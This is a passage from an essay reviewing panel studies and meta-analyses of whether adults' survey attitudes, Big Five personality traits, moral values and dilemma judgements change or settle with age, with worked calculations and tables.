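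The constant c is the same for everyone. β measures consistency, and is near 0 if people answer at random and near 1 if their earlier answers predict the third one well. φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If φ is 0.5, the two are equally informative, as the settled dispositions model implies. If φ is 1, the first answer doesn't help predict the third once the second is known, as the active updating model implies.

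### Four years of American answers

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions about attitudes, beliefs and behaviour from three General Social Survey panels between 2006 and 2014. The adults in each panel answered three times, about two years apart. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey checked whether letting φ vary improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. For 75 questions it didn't, so those showed no sign of updating. The other 108 showed some, but usually not much. Most of the 183 estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

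One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering around a fixed baseline, the order of their answers would have been random, and about half (129) would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of persistent change. This question showed more updating than most, with a φ of 0.62.

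The figure of 18 probably understates the number who really changed, because the expected 129 already includes half of the people who changed for good. If 37 of the 257 changed persistently and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, that gives the 147 people who kept their new answer. Those 37 people are 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimated that persistent change affected under 1% of the sample on most questions and never more than 5%. The same correction would roughly double those limits. Even so, about six in seven of the switches on abortion were temporary.

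But a persistent change that is rare in a four-year panel can be fairly common over an adult life. If a random 1.6% of adults made such a change every two years, about 28% would make at least one in forty years.

People who take a survey more than once might repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, which would hide real change. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this explains much, because people's answers fluctuated far more than they would if everyone were trying to be consistent.

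Age made less difference than the impressionable-years hypothesis suggests. Kiley and Vaisey compared people above and below every dividing age from 20 to 45, and counted an age difference if it appeared at more than half of those ages. Only 22 of the 108 questions with signs of updating showed such a difference, and younger people updated more on 14 of them. Signs of updating disappeared after age 30 when people were asked whether most people can be trusted and whether they were liberal or conservative. Updating on government health care spending continued after 30, but at a lower level.

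On the other eight questions, older people updated more. These included whether ageing parents should live with their adult children and whether suicide is acceptable after bankruptcy. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear view of such things until they have to think about them. The remaining 86 questions showed no consistent age pattern. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally become less open to changing their views at thirty, but there was so little lasting change at any age that a real age difference would be easy to miss.

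Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked these results with a different method. They tested how well each model reproduced the pattern of all three answers, rather than only how well it predicted the third. If people have fixed baselines, each answer is equally likely to stray from the baseline, but if changes persist, the second answer tends to lie between the first and third.

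They analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 datasets from the same 183 questions. A settled dispositions model fitted best in 71% of the datasets and an active updating model in 16%, while in the rest neither fitted clearly better. Among the questions that appeared in all three panels, the settled dispositions model fitted better every time for 69. The updating model did so for only three, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so a change in the answer should last.

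For 58 questions, however, the evidence favoured settled dispositions in at least one panel and updating in another. Events during a particular panel may explain some of these mixed results. Vaisey and Kiley also point out that persistent change may sometimes be too rare for samples of this size to detect reliably. They add that a settled attitude could still change permanently if circumstances changed.

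### How slow change can look settled

Measurement error makes updating harder to detect. It affects one interview and not the next, so it looks like a change that fades and pulls φ towards 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this, and a short calculation shows how strong the effect can be.

Suppose the active updating model is right, so every true change becomes the starting point for the next answer. Let people's true positions correlate at 0.98 from each year to the next, as in the earlier example of slowly changing values, and let the interviews be two years apart. If r is the observed correlation between neighbouring interviews and s is the one between the first and third, then

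φ = (r − rs) ÷ (r − rs + s − r²)

With a reliability of 0.8, r is 0.8 × 0.98² = 0.768 and s is 0.8 × 0.98⁴ = 0.738, so the formula gives a φ of 0.58. The table shows the results for other reliabilities, with a frozen population in the last row for comparison.

| Reliability | True yearly stability | φ | True correlation after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
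| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

So if people's views changed slowly but every change lasted, we would expect a φ between 0.5 and 0.6, the usual result in the American panels. After forty years, their positions would be only moderately related to their original ones. A low φ is therefore good evidence against rapid, lasting change, but poor evidence that views have stopped changing.

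Noise may not be the whole explanation. If it were, φ should be clearly lower on less reliable questions, but Kiley and Vaisey found only a weak correlation (0.165) between φ and earlier estimates of reliability. Longer panels are a better test, because persistent changes add up over the years.

### Longer panels

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar things. The measures covered between 3 and 36 years. Instead of giving each person a fixed baseline, Lersch gave each person a straight line that could rise, fall or stay flat, with temporary fluctuations around it:

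answer = personal starting point + personal trend × years + fluctuation

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the model with personal trends did best on 297 of the 428 measures and the settled dispositions model on 112. The strict active updating model did best on none, and the remaining 19 measures were inconclusive. So on most measures, at least some adults were slowly moving away from where they had started.

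The average change was small, about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move someone from the median to about the 53rd percentile. Lersch agrees that persistent changes are small compared with the differences between people, and that answers fluctuate a lot from year to year. But he concludes that people keep changing persistently through life, whereas Kiley and Vaisey had called such change uncommon among adults.

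Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, think the argument had turned on an unhelpful question. A big enough sample, followed for long enough, will show some persistent change on almost anything. Sorting survey questions into those with change and those without therefore reveals little about how much people change. They measured the amount instead, using Lersch's personal trend lines to divide the variation in answers into stable differences between people, steady change within people, and leftover fluctuation and error. Their main measure leaves out the last part:

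ω = variation from change ÷ (variation from change + variation from stable differences)

They calculated ω (omega) for 609 questions from Lersch's six panels and the General Social Survey. It ranged from practically zero to 26%, with a median of 9.4%. It was low for religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties. Most of the questions with ω above 20% were about life satisfaction, respondents' finances, or particular leaders and parties. Fluctuation and error, which ω excludes, accounted for more than four times as much variation as steady change did.

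The 9.4% figure is compatible with quite large movements. Suppose people's average positions over a panel of ten interviews have a standard deviation of 1. During the panel, half of them move steadily up by 1, and the other half move steadily down by 1. Each person's scores then have a variance of about 0.10 around their own average, compared with a variance of 1 between people's averages. That makes ω equal to 0.10 ÷ 1.10, or about 9%, which is close to the median that Edelmann and colleagues found, even though everyone has moved by a full standard deviation.

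This is hard to reconcile with Lersch's 0.07 if that figure is the distance a typical person moved, but easier if it is an average in which many rises and falls cancel out. Part of the 9.4% is also probably random error, because a trend line fitted to someone's answers follows some of the error in them. A fairer test is whether the trend helps predict answers the researchers left out when fitting it. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, applies a test of this kind to several attitude questions in a British panel and reports that allowing for systematic change improved the predictions very little. So individual trends may be real but too small or too irregular to help much in forecasting one person's answers.

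Edelmann and colleagues conclude that change in adulthood is not the main reason adults differ from one another. A revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, with 610 questions, supports this. The evidence is good for differences at the time of the panels, but it is weaker evidence that childhood and youth produced those differences, because a person's baseline includes everything that happened before the first interview. If a woman joins a panel at 55, after a divorce, a change of religion and thirty years of work, the effects of all three count as stable differences. Edelmann and colleagues recognise this problem but still think early life is the most likely source of most differences.

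Straight lines also miss some kinds of change. If someone turns against military spending at 35 and returns to their old view at 45, the line through their answers may be flat, and the model treats ten years of sincere opposition as fluctuation. A sudden conversion followed by decades of stability doesn't fit a straight line well either. Edelmann and colleagues also found that ω usually fell when they dropped each person's last interview, which suggests that longer studies would find more change.

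The amount of change also varied with education. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, ω was higher among people without a college degree than among graduates, though usually by less than two percentage points. On the question about whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, it was almost four times as high. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views, but graduates also differ from other people in age and social class, so the comparison can't establish that college is the cause.

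### Where adults did change

Some of the clearest persistent changes were in habits and affiliations. In Vaisey and Kiley's datasets, religious behaviour such as churchgoing showed updating half the time, and social behaviour such as going to bars did so 41% of the time. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help to keep these changes going. Someone who starts attending a church makes friends there and then has more reason to attend, while a private change of opinion doesn't get this kind of support.

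Party identification is similar. In Kiley and Vaisey's results, it showed more updating than any other political question, and did so at all ages. Party loyalty is among the most stable political attitudes, but it can still show the most updating because φ measures whether changes last, not how many people change. Few Americans switched parties, and those who did tended to stay switched. By contrast, when people over 30 changed position on the liberal-conservative scale, they usually moved back.

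Some answers may have changed because the thing being asked about changed, even if the person's values didn't. The highest φ was for confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. It was 0.95 in the 2008 to 2012 panel, when Barack Obama became president between the first two interviews, but only 0.57 in the 2010 to 2014 panel, when he was president throughout. A voter who trusted George W. Bush and distrusted Obama would count as updating without having changed any political view. Questions about whether the government spends too much on something have the same problem, since the amount it spends can change. A high φ or ω on such questions is weak evidence that people's values changed.

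Gay rights are a better example of adults changing their minds. All six questions on the subject in Kiley and Vaisey's study showed updating. Support in polls also rose too fast for cohort replacement to explain. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) cites one series in which support rose 29 percentage points in eleven years. Replacing about 2% of adults a year could have added at most 22 points.

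Lee and Mutz followed 1,378 American adults from 2008 to 2016 and asked them three times whether they supported same-sex marriage, only civil unions, or neither. Between one interview and the next, 16% to 29% changed their answer, mostly towards more support. Older people shifted as much as younger people, and sex, race, income, region and college education made no clear difference either. Lee and Mutz attribute part of the change to people getting to know someone gay, becoming less religious or gaining more education.

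In the survey for Pew Research Center's *Changing Minds* (2013), 14% of Americans said they had changed their minds in favour of same-sex marriage. But Pew also attributed much of the overall rise in support to the arrival of the Millennial generation.

Attitudes to homosexuality were also among the most stable in the General Social Survey panels, in the sense that people largely kept their rank order even as the average moved. Ekstam, in *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan*, found that average support for same-sex marriage rose by about 15% in four years, while people's answers at the start and end correlated at 0.70, compared with 0.59 for calling oneself liberal or conservative. Rank-order stability increased with age, from an estimated coefficient of 0.61 at 18 to 0.79 at 80. This is compatible with Lee and Mutz's finding that all ages moved, because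 their finding concerns averages.

Ekstam also examined whether people thought sex between two adults of the same sex was wrong, which is closer to a moral judgement than a view about marriage law. Average acceptance also rose, by about 7%, but less than support for same-sex marriage did.

Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* describes same-sex marriage as an outlier among generally stable American attitudes. Opinion on marijuana suggests that it may be less of an outlier than it appears from φ. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on marijuana legalisation, and inferred that cohort replacement had driven most of the recent change. Yet *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) reports that support rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years. Replacing a fifth of the adult population could hardly produce that rise. If 65% of the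 newcomers supported legalisation, compared with 25% of the people they replaced, support would have risen by only 8 points.

Many living adults must have changed their minds about marijuana too, and φ can miss this kind of change. If everyone's support rises by the same amount, the constant c in Kiley and Vaisey's equation absorbs the rise and φ does not change.

Even when an average clearly moves, it is hard to say how many people moved with it. Keskintürk and colleagues break the average change into three parts:

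average change = share of people who changed × average size of their change × net direction

The net direction is the share of changers who moved up minus the share who moved down. An average rise of 0.1 could mean that everyone moved up by 0.1, that a tenth of people moved up by 1 and nobody else moved, or that everyone moved by 0.2, three quarters of them up and one quarter down. Survey answers contain too much error for researchers to distinguish these cases just by looking at each person's answers. Using simulations, Keskintürk and colleagues found that the marijuana data were compatible both with many people becoming somewhat more favourable and with a small group switching sides completely. They could reliably identify which individuals had changed only under narrow conditions. The distinction matters because most people's views may have stopped changing if only a small group switched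 sides, but not if everyone drifted a little.

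## Do personality traits settle?

Personality questionnaires cover broader habits than opinion surveys do, such as whether someone is usually kind or finishes what they start. If anything about adults is fixed, these habits seem likely to be. William James wrote in 1890 that in most people character has set like plaster by age thirty. About a century later, Paul Costa and Robert McCrae borrowed the phrase for their conclusion that personality hardly changes in adulthood.

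Costa and McCrae wrote after a period when many psychologists doubted that people had stable personalities. As Graham, Weston and colleagues recount in *Trajectories of Big Five Personality Traits* (2020), the field went from one extreme to the other before most researchers moved to a position in between. *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, a 2025 paper about students, presents a milder version of the plaster claim: meaningful change takes years or decades, whereas James's version ruled out even slow change.

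Of the five broad traits, agreeableness (being warm, considerate and cooperative) has the most to do with caring about others. Conscientiousness comes next, because helping someone often means keeping a promise after it has become inconvenient. Extraversion (being sociable and assertive), openness (curiosity and a liking for new ideas) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low moods) are less relevant. Even agreeableness is only indirect evidence about caring, because how pleasant people are in person may not reflect how much they care about strangers.

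### When people stop changing places

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combines 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies, adjusted to a common interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. If these figures are right, people do settle, as James claimed, but about twenty years later than he thought.

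Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) repeated this analysis in *Personality Stability and Change*, using studies published since 2005 that covered 189 samples and 178,503 people. Many of these studies used questionnaires designed for the five traits, unlike most of the older ones. Rank-order stability again rose through childhood and adolescence, but it levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after 25. This result is closer to the impressionable-years pattern than were the party loyalties of Jennings and Stoker's former students, which kept getting firmer into their thirties.

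Olaru and Allemand (2021), in *Correlated personality change across time and age*, also found no later rise in stability, and the retest correlations didn't depend on age. They used two American panels, one following 3,250 people for 18 years and the other following 4,145 for 12 years, with participants aged 20 to 95 at the start. They estimated stability separately at every age, giving most weight to the people closest to it, because sorting people into decades would have put a 29-year-old and a 31-year-old in different groups.

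Stability may even fall in old age. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, compared people of different ages in an Australian panel of 15,465 and a German one of 21,777. In Australia, stability clearly declined after age 50 over intervals of four, eight and twelve years. The German results were more mixed but mostly showed a decline too. Changes in health seemed to account for the decline. Other researchers have missed it, perhaps because people who become ill tend to drop out of panels, so an analysis restricted to those who answer every time leaves out many of the people who changed.

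I think the old-age decline is weak evidence of a change in character, though, because someone in constant pain will go to fewer parties whether or not their personality has changed.

### What a plateau leaves open

When rank-order stability plateaus, the rate at which people change places becomes steady but doesn't necessarily fall to zero. Suppose the questionnaires behind Roberts and DelVecchio's correlation of 0.74 over 6.7 years had a reliability of 0.8. Dividing by the reliability gives a true correlation of about 0.93, or 0.988 a year. At that rate, the correlation would fall to about 0.63 after forty years, even if stability stayed at its plateau. But if the reliability was only 0.74, measurement error would account for the whole shortfall from a perfect correlation, and nobody's rank would have changed.

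Longer intervals help to settle this, as they did with the Dutch data on values. Olaru and Allemand found that correlations fell as the interval lengthened, and they cite a meta-analysis with an average correlation of about 0.60 after fifteen years. So some of the change is real. It is unclear whether the correlation keeps falling, as in the updating model of survey answers, or levels off, as in the settled model.

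The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, thinks it levels off. Schimmack analysed a large German panel that measured the five traits in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. His model divides the differences between people, after removing measurement error, into a part that never changes and a part that fades:

true correlation after n years = fixed share + (1 − fixed share) × (yearly persistence)ⁿ

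For agreeableness, the fixed share was 0.69 and the yearly persistence was 0.65. If someone became more agreeable than usual, about 18% of the increase would remain four years later. The other traits had fixed shares between 0.64 and 0.74, and temporary changes in them lasted somewhat longer.

The table compares these estimates with an invented population in which every change lasts and the true yearly stability is 0.97.

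| Years between surveys | Every change lasts | Schimmack's estimates for agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The two populations look the same if researchers measure them only at the start and after twelve years, but they will develop very differently afterward. With four rounds of data, Schimmack could see the shape of the curve between those points. Still, twelve years is a short time to establish that a baseline never changes, because one that shifted slowly over forty years could easily look fixed.

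*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) covered a much longer interval, comparing the answers that 1,795 Americans gave in high school with their answers fifty years later. The average rank-order correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. The correction is somewhat uncertain because it relied on a separate group of only 38 people who took the questionnaire twice.

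At first sight, 0.31 seems to count against the plaster claim, because it is about what we would get if people changed rank at a constant rate all their lives, with a true yearly stability of 0.977. Conley's older estimate is close to this, at 0.98 a year, which Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) extends to 0.36 over fifty years.

But the participants were about sixteen when they first answered, and much of the reshuffling may have happened before they were thirty. Roberts and DelVecchio's correlation for the college years, divided by a reliability of 0.8, is about 0.68 over 6.7 years. Over two such intervals, from sixteen to about thirty, the correlation would fall to 0.46. If the correlation from thirty onwards was then 0.69, as in Schimmack's estimates for agreeableness, the correlation over the full fifty years would be 0.46 × 0.69, or about 0.32. So a population that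 mostly settled by thirty could produce nearly the same figure as one that never settled. Distinguishing between these two cases would take a third measurement at around thirty, which Damian and colleagues did not have.

An even longer study found almost no stability. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris and colleagues (2016) followed up about 170 people whose teachers had rated them at fourteen. Damian and colleagues report that the correlations between the teachers' ratings and the participants' own ratings at seventy-seven ranged from −0.05 to 0.12. They also point out that teachers and pupils may have judged the same person differently, and that the ratings used a single question for each characteristic, so the study is weak evidence that personality had changed completely.

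### Do adults become more mature?

Many personality psychologists think that as people get older, they become on average more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, and so better at handling relationships and responsibilities. They call this the maturity principle.

The main early evidence was a meta-analysis of 92 samples by Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006), *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course*. They found that conscientiousness and emotional stability rose, especially between ages 20 and 40, while agreeableness changed only in old age. According to Damian and colleagues, the changes within particular decades were a quarter or a third of a standard deviation, and adding them up suggested a full standard deviation for some traits between 20 and 70. But the studies lasted seven years on average, and hardly any had followed the same people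 through the whole change.

Schimmack objects to estimating lifelong change by combining short studies. Replication Index's *The black box of meta analysis* (2019) calculates that if conscientiousness rose by half a standard deviation over forty years, it would rise by only about 0.12 standard deviations in one decade, a change easily confused with the effect of a flawed questionnaire or an unusual sample. Replication Index's *Personality Change in the MIDUS* (2019) contrasts the meta-analysis with a single study in which 1,779 people in their late thirties and forties took the same test nine years apart and their average scores hardly changed.

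Replication Index's *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* adds a theoretical objection. If people need mature traits to work and raise children, they should have them by early adulthood, so continued maturation through middle age is odd. Schimmack also doubts that one end of each trait is the mature one, since very agreeable people are easy to exploit.

Graham and colleagues' results seem to support him. They applied the same model to 16 samples totaling more than 60,000 people. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) later combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 people. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations.

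| Trait | Average change per decade (Graham and colleagues) | Net change from 15 to 90 (Wright and colleagues) | Sum of yearly movements from 15 to 90 (Wright and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.02 | +0.22 | 1.48 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.05 | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.09 | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Neuroticism | −0.05 | −0.40 | 1.43 |

Schimmack considers the fall in conscientiousness in the first column especially damaging to the maturity principle. But most of Graham and colleagues' participants were middle-aged or older. In the samples that allowed a comparison of age groups, conscientiousness rose somewhat among people who joined before age 60 and fell among those who joined later, so an average over both groups is weak evidence about change at thirty.

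Schimmack's own analysis of the German panel also showed some maturation. Conscientiousness rose steeply from 17 to 20, continued to rise until about 35, and then stayed roughly level. Starting work seemed to account for part of the rise. This pattern fits James's claim that character sets like plaster fairly well, though it sets a few years later than he said. It also fits a version of the maturity principle in which maturation stops in the mid-thirties, but not the stronger claim that people keep maturing throughout adult life.

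It is harder to tell how agreeableness changes with age, because age equals year of survey minus year of birth. Schimmack found a small decline with age in most versions of his model and a large one when he allowed for both period and generation, though he acknowledges that the latter may overcorrect. Wright and colleagues, whose data include the same German panel, found a small rise. They treated the effects of period and generation as irregular departures from a smooth age curve, so they attributed any steady trend to age. The data can show a bend in the curve, such as the levelling off of conscientiousness at 35. But whether the whole curve slopes up or down depends on an assumption, so neither result for agreeableness is secure.

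Wright and colleagues found a small net change in agreeableness. A rise of 0.22 standard deviations would take a person from the median to about the 59th percentile over 75 years, some of them in adolescence.

Wright and colleagues' case for greater change rests partly on the last column, which adds up every yearly movement in the average, regardless of direction. This usefully counts a rise in youth and a fall in old age as two changes, but it also counts errors, which can't cancel out when every movement is counted as positive. If the estimated average at each age had a random error of only 0.018 standard deviations, the errors alone would add up to about 1.5 over 75 years, roughly the figure for agreeableness. Their net figures are therefore better evidence of change than their cumulative ones.

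They also asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents expected less change in the five traits than in nearly everything else, including self-esteem and life satisfaction. In the panels, conscientiousness and life satisfaction changed by similar net amounts, about half a standard deviation. So people probably underestimate how much personality changes compared with other things, but that doesn't mean the changes are large.

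The two sides are closer on the amount of change than their language suggests. In Damian and colleagues' study, traits changed by an average of half a standard deviation over fifty years, mostly towards maturity. A 2019 review by Costa, McCrae and Löckenhoff, which Schimmack cites, put the change at about one point per decade on a scale where a standard deviation is ten points, which is also half a standard deviation over fifty years. Bleidorn and colleagues used 276 samples with 242,542 people for this part of their work. They found slightly less total change than earlier estimates, although emotional stability rose more than expected.

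Damian and colleagues had hoped the total change would show whether people return to a set point or keep accumulating changes. A full standard deviation would have favoured accumulation. Half a standard deviation is harder to interpret, because a population that changed a good deal before thirty and very little afterwards could also reach it.

Averages also hide individual changes that go in opposite directions. Damian and colleagues counted people as changed only if their scores differed by more than measurement error would plausibly produce. By this standard, between 20% and 60% of participants changed, depending on the trait. The evidence is more mixed for agreeableness in later adulthood. Graham and colleagues had eleven samples that measured it, and in about half they detected that some people were rising or falling faster than others. In the rest, a single shared trend described people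 about as well as separate trends for each person.

Broad trait scores may also miss some change. Bleidorn and colleagues found that narrow parts of traits were less stable than the traits themselves. For example, someone could become more compassionate and less polite over twenty years and end with the same agreeableness score.

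## Do moral values and moral judgements settle?

Surveys of values come closer to measuring how much people care about others than personality questionnaires do, because two of Schwartz's ten value types concern other people's welfare. Benevolence is care for the people in one's own life. Universalism is care for everyone, including strangers, and for nature. In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues analysed, people rated values such as "helpful" and "a world at peace" from 1 to 7 as guiding principles in their lives.

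### Slow change among Dutch adults

The fall in the Dutch correlations from 0.53 to 0.44 over twelve years implied a true yearly stability of about 0.98, if changes accumulate at a steady rate. The surveys in between, which were one, two or three years apart, provide a check on that assumption. The last two columns of the table show what two models predict for those shorter gaps when both are set to match the one-year and twelve-year figures. The fading model's speed is taken from Schimmack's estimates for agreeableness, in which about a third of any temporary change disappears each year.

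| Years between surveys | Observed average correlation | If every change lasts | If changes fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.531 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.483 |
| 12 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.441 |

The correlation barely fell at first and then kept falling, much as it would if small changes added up. If people were only fluctuating around fixed baselines, most of the drop should have come in the first three years. But changes that take a decade to fade would produce a similar pattern. The figures also pool all ages, so young people may account for much of the accumulation.

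The twelve-year correlations within each generation suggest that they are responsible for some of it:

| Generation | Average age in 2008 | People | Benevolence | Universalism | All nine values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 21 | 106 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Generation X | 37 | 343 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Baby-boomers | 54 | 865 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Silent generation | 68 | 285 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

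Benevolence was the Millennials' least stable value. The sample included only 106 Millennials, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.42, but even 0.42 is below the figure for Generation X. So people's ranking relative to one another in how much they said they cared about those close to them changed a great deal between about 21 and 33, and much less from the late thirties.

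If the reliability was 0.55 in every generation, as the pooled figures imply, true year-to-year stability across the nine values was about 0.96 among Millennials, 0.98 in Generation X, 0.986 among baby-boomers and 0.973 in the oldest generation. At the baby-boomers' rate, the correlation over thirty years would be about 0.66. Leijen and colleagues suggest that thoughts of death may alter what old people value, but also that some may have had more trouble understanding the questions. That would lower the reliability, so the lower stability in the oldest generation may not reflect renewed change.

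Average levels show a similar pattern. Benevolence rose slightly, and only among Millennials. Universalism rose in every generation except the oldest. It rose fastest among Millennials, who gained about 0.2 points in twelve years, roughly half the gap between them and the oldest generation in 2008.

### Two analyses of the same panel

Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) but reached a different conclusion about ageing. They found that universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, and just as fast at 59 as at 39. Over a decade, that would take someone from the median to about the 58th percentile. Benevolence didn't change on average, because it rose among younger adults and fell among older ones. They concluded that people's values keep changing throughout adulthood, though more slowly after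 youth.

The two teams selected participants differently. Leijen and colleagues kept only the 1,599 people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who answered the first. People who stay in a panel for twelve years may be unusually settled or public-spirited. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included anyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered the values questions fully at least once. This gave them 10,860 people and a better chance of detecting small changes, but the average participant had answered only about three times. Their data also stopped at 2019, to keep the pandemic from affecting the results.

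The two studies also grouped the phrases differently. The earlier study counted "freedom" towards self-direction and "a world of beauty" towards universalism. The 2024 study counted "freedom" towards universalism and "a world of beauty" towards stimulation, the taste for excitement. The two universalism scores can therefore change differently even when the same person fills in the same form.

The biggest disagreement is over whether differences between old and young people reflect age or generation. If a woman of 70 gives more weight to universalism than a woman of 30, Leijen and colleagues' model would attribute nearly all of that gap to generation, because it gives each generation its own starting level and measures age only relative to the generation's average age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu entered age directly, alongside ten groups of birth years, and their model would attribute most of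 the gap to age.

They could attempt this because new people kept joining the panel. Someone who joined at 40 in 2008 was born eight years before someone who joined at 40 in 2016, so comparing the two should show the effect of generation. But this works only if the survey year did not also affect their answers. Smallenbroek and Stanciu adjusted for unemployment and economic growth, but not for other events of those years, such as terrorism or the refugee crisis. The disagreement over generations is therefore the old problem of separating the effects of age, period and birth year, which a larger sample can't solve.

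The two teams' findings on change within individuals are easier to compare, and they mostly agree. Both teams found the fastest change among the youngest adults. They disagree about universalism after about age sixty, when Leijen and colleagues found no change and Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a slow rise.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in scores was within people rather than between them. They treat this as a sign of how much values change, but it is a poor one because that half includes measurement error. Their breakdown shows that personal trends accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in benevolence and 1.9% in universalism, while lasting differences between people accounted for 46% and 48%. On the ω scale of Edelmann and colleagues, which excludes fluctuation and error, both values would score about 4%, less than half the median for the survey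 questions in the Edelmann study. However, three interviews leave little time for a trend to appear.

Scoring values relative to one another also hid a change that affected all of them. People rated every value as less important when unemployment was higher and more important when the economy grew faster. People may care less about everything in a recession, or they may only answer questionnaires less enthusiastically.

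### Germans from their twenties to their forties

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed Germans for longer. Their larger sample, from a national panel, included 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978 who answered between 1990 and 2016. The panel measured concern for others with two questions, one about being there for other people and one about social and political involvement.

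On a four-point scale, the average rose by 0.15 over twenty-six years, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the rise came between the mid-twenties and the late thirties, and by the mid-forties there was no clear change. People's rank order also became somewhat more stable. The four-year correlation rose from 0.49 between the ages of about 35 and 39 to 0.56 between about 42 and 46.

Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values develop throughout life, but nobody in their sample was older than about fifty. The levelling off in the forties is also consistent with values settling at forty rather than twenty-five. Everyone in the sample was born within a dozen years, so German reunification or the financial crisis could explain some of the change.

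The smaller sample was 242 people with ties to the peace movement, whom researchers first recruited as children and teenagers in 1985. Between the ages of about 28 and 46, their concern for others rose by about 0.2 points on a nine-point scale. Their rank order became less stable with age, with correlations over three and a half years falling from 0.69 in their early thirties to 0.48 in their forties. Highly educated activists who volunteer for a survey for thirty years are not typical, but their results show that rank order does not always become more stable in middle age.

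In an American study, *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) measured more directly how people weigh themselves against others. They surveyed 864 adults aged 18 to 63 four times, about a year apart. One scale measured "unmitigated self-interest", the belief that personal interest is the main source of good in life. People became less self-interested and less materialistic as they grew older. Their rank order stayed largely the same over the three years. It was almost as stable as their rank order on personality traits, and on some scales it was more stable among older people.

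A third of the participants had dropped out by the last survey, and selfish people may have been more likely to do so. Thalmayer and colleagues also cite research in which most young Americans and Israelis said that becoming a mature adult means becoming more considerate. Some people who believe this may learn to describe themselves as considerate at about the age when they think they ought to be.

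### The same dilemma a week later

Moral judgements about particular cases are a harder test of stability than ratings of abstract values, because someone can rate "helpful" a 7 for life without ever having to choose whom to help. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (the person should definitely do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed.

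The average correlation between the two ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other, typically moving three or four points. The reversals were spread widely across the group. In all, 54% of participants reversed at least once, close to the 60% or so expected if everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma.

People might have had good reasons to change their minds, since a week is long enough to think about a dilemma or discuss it with others. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round, which 241 completed properly. People who had found good reasons should usually have kept their new judgements. Instead, the odds of a reversal in the third round were almost five times as high if the person had already reversed on that dilemma in the second. A second reversal returns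 people to their original side, so many of the changes had not lasted.

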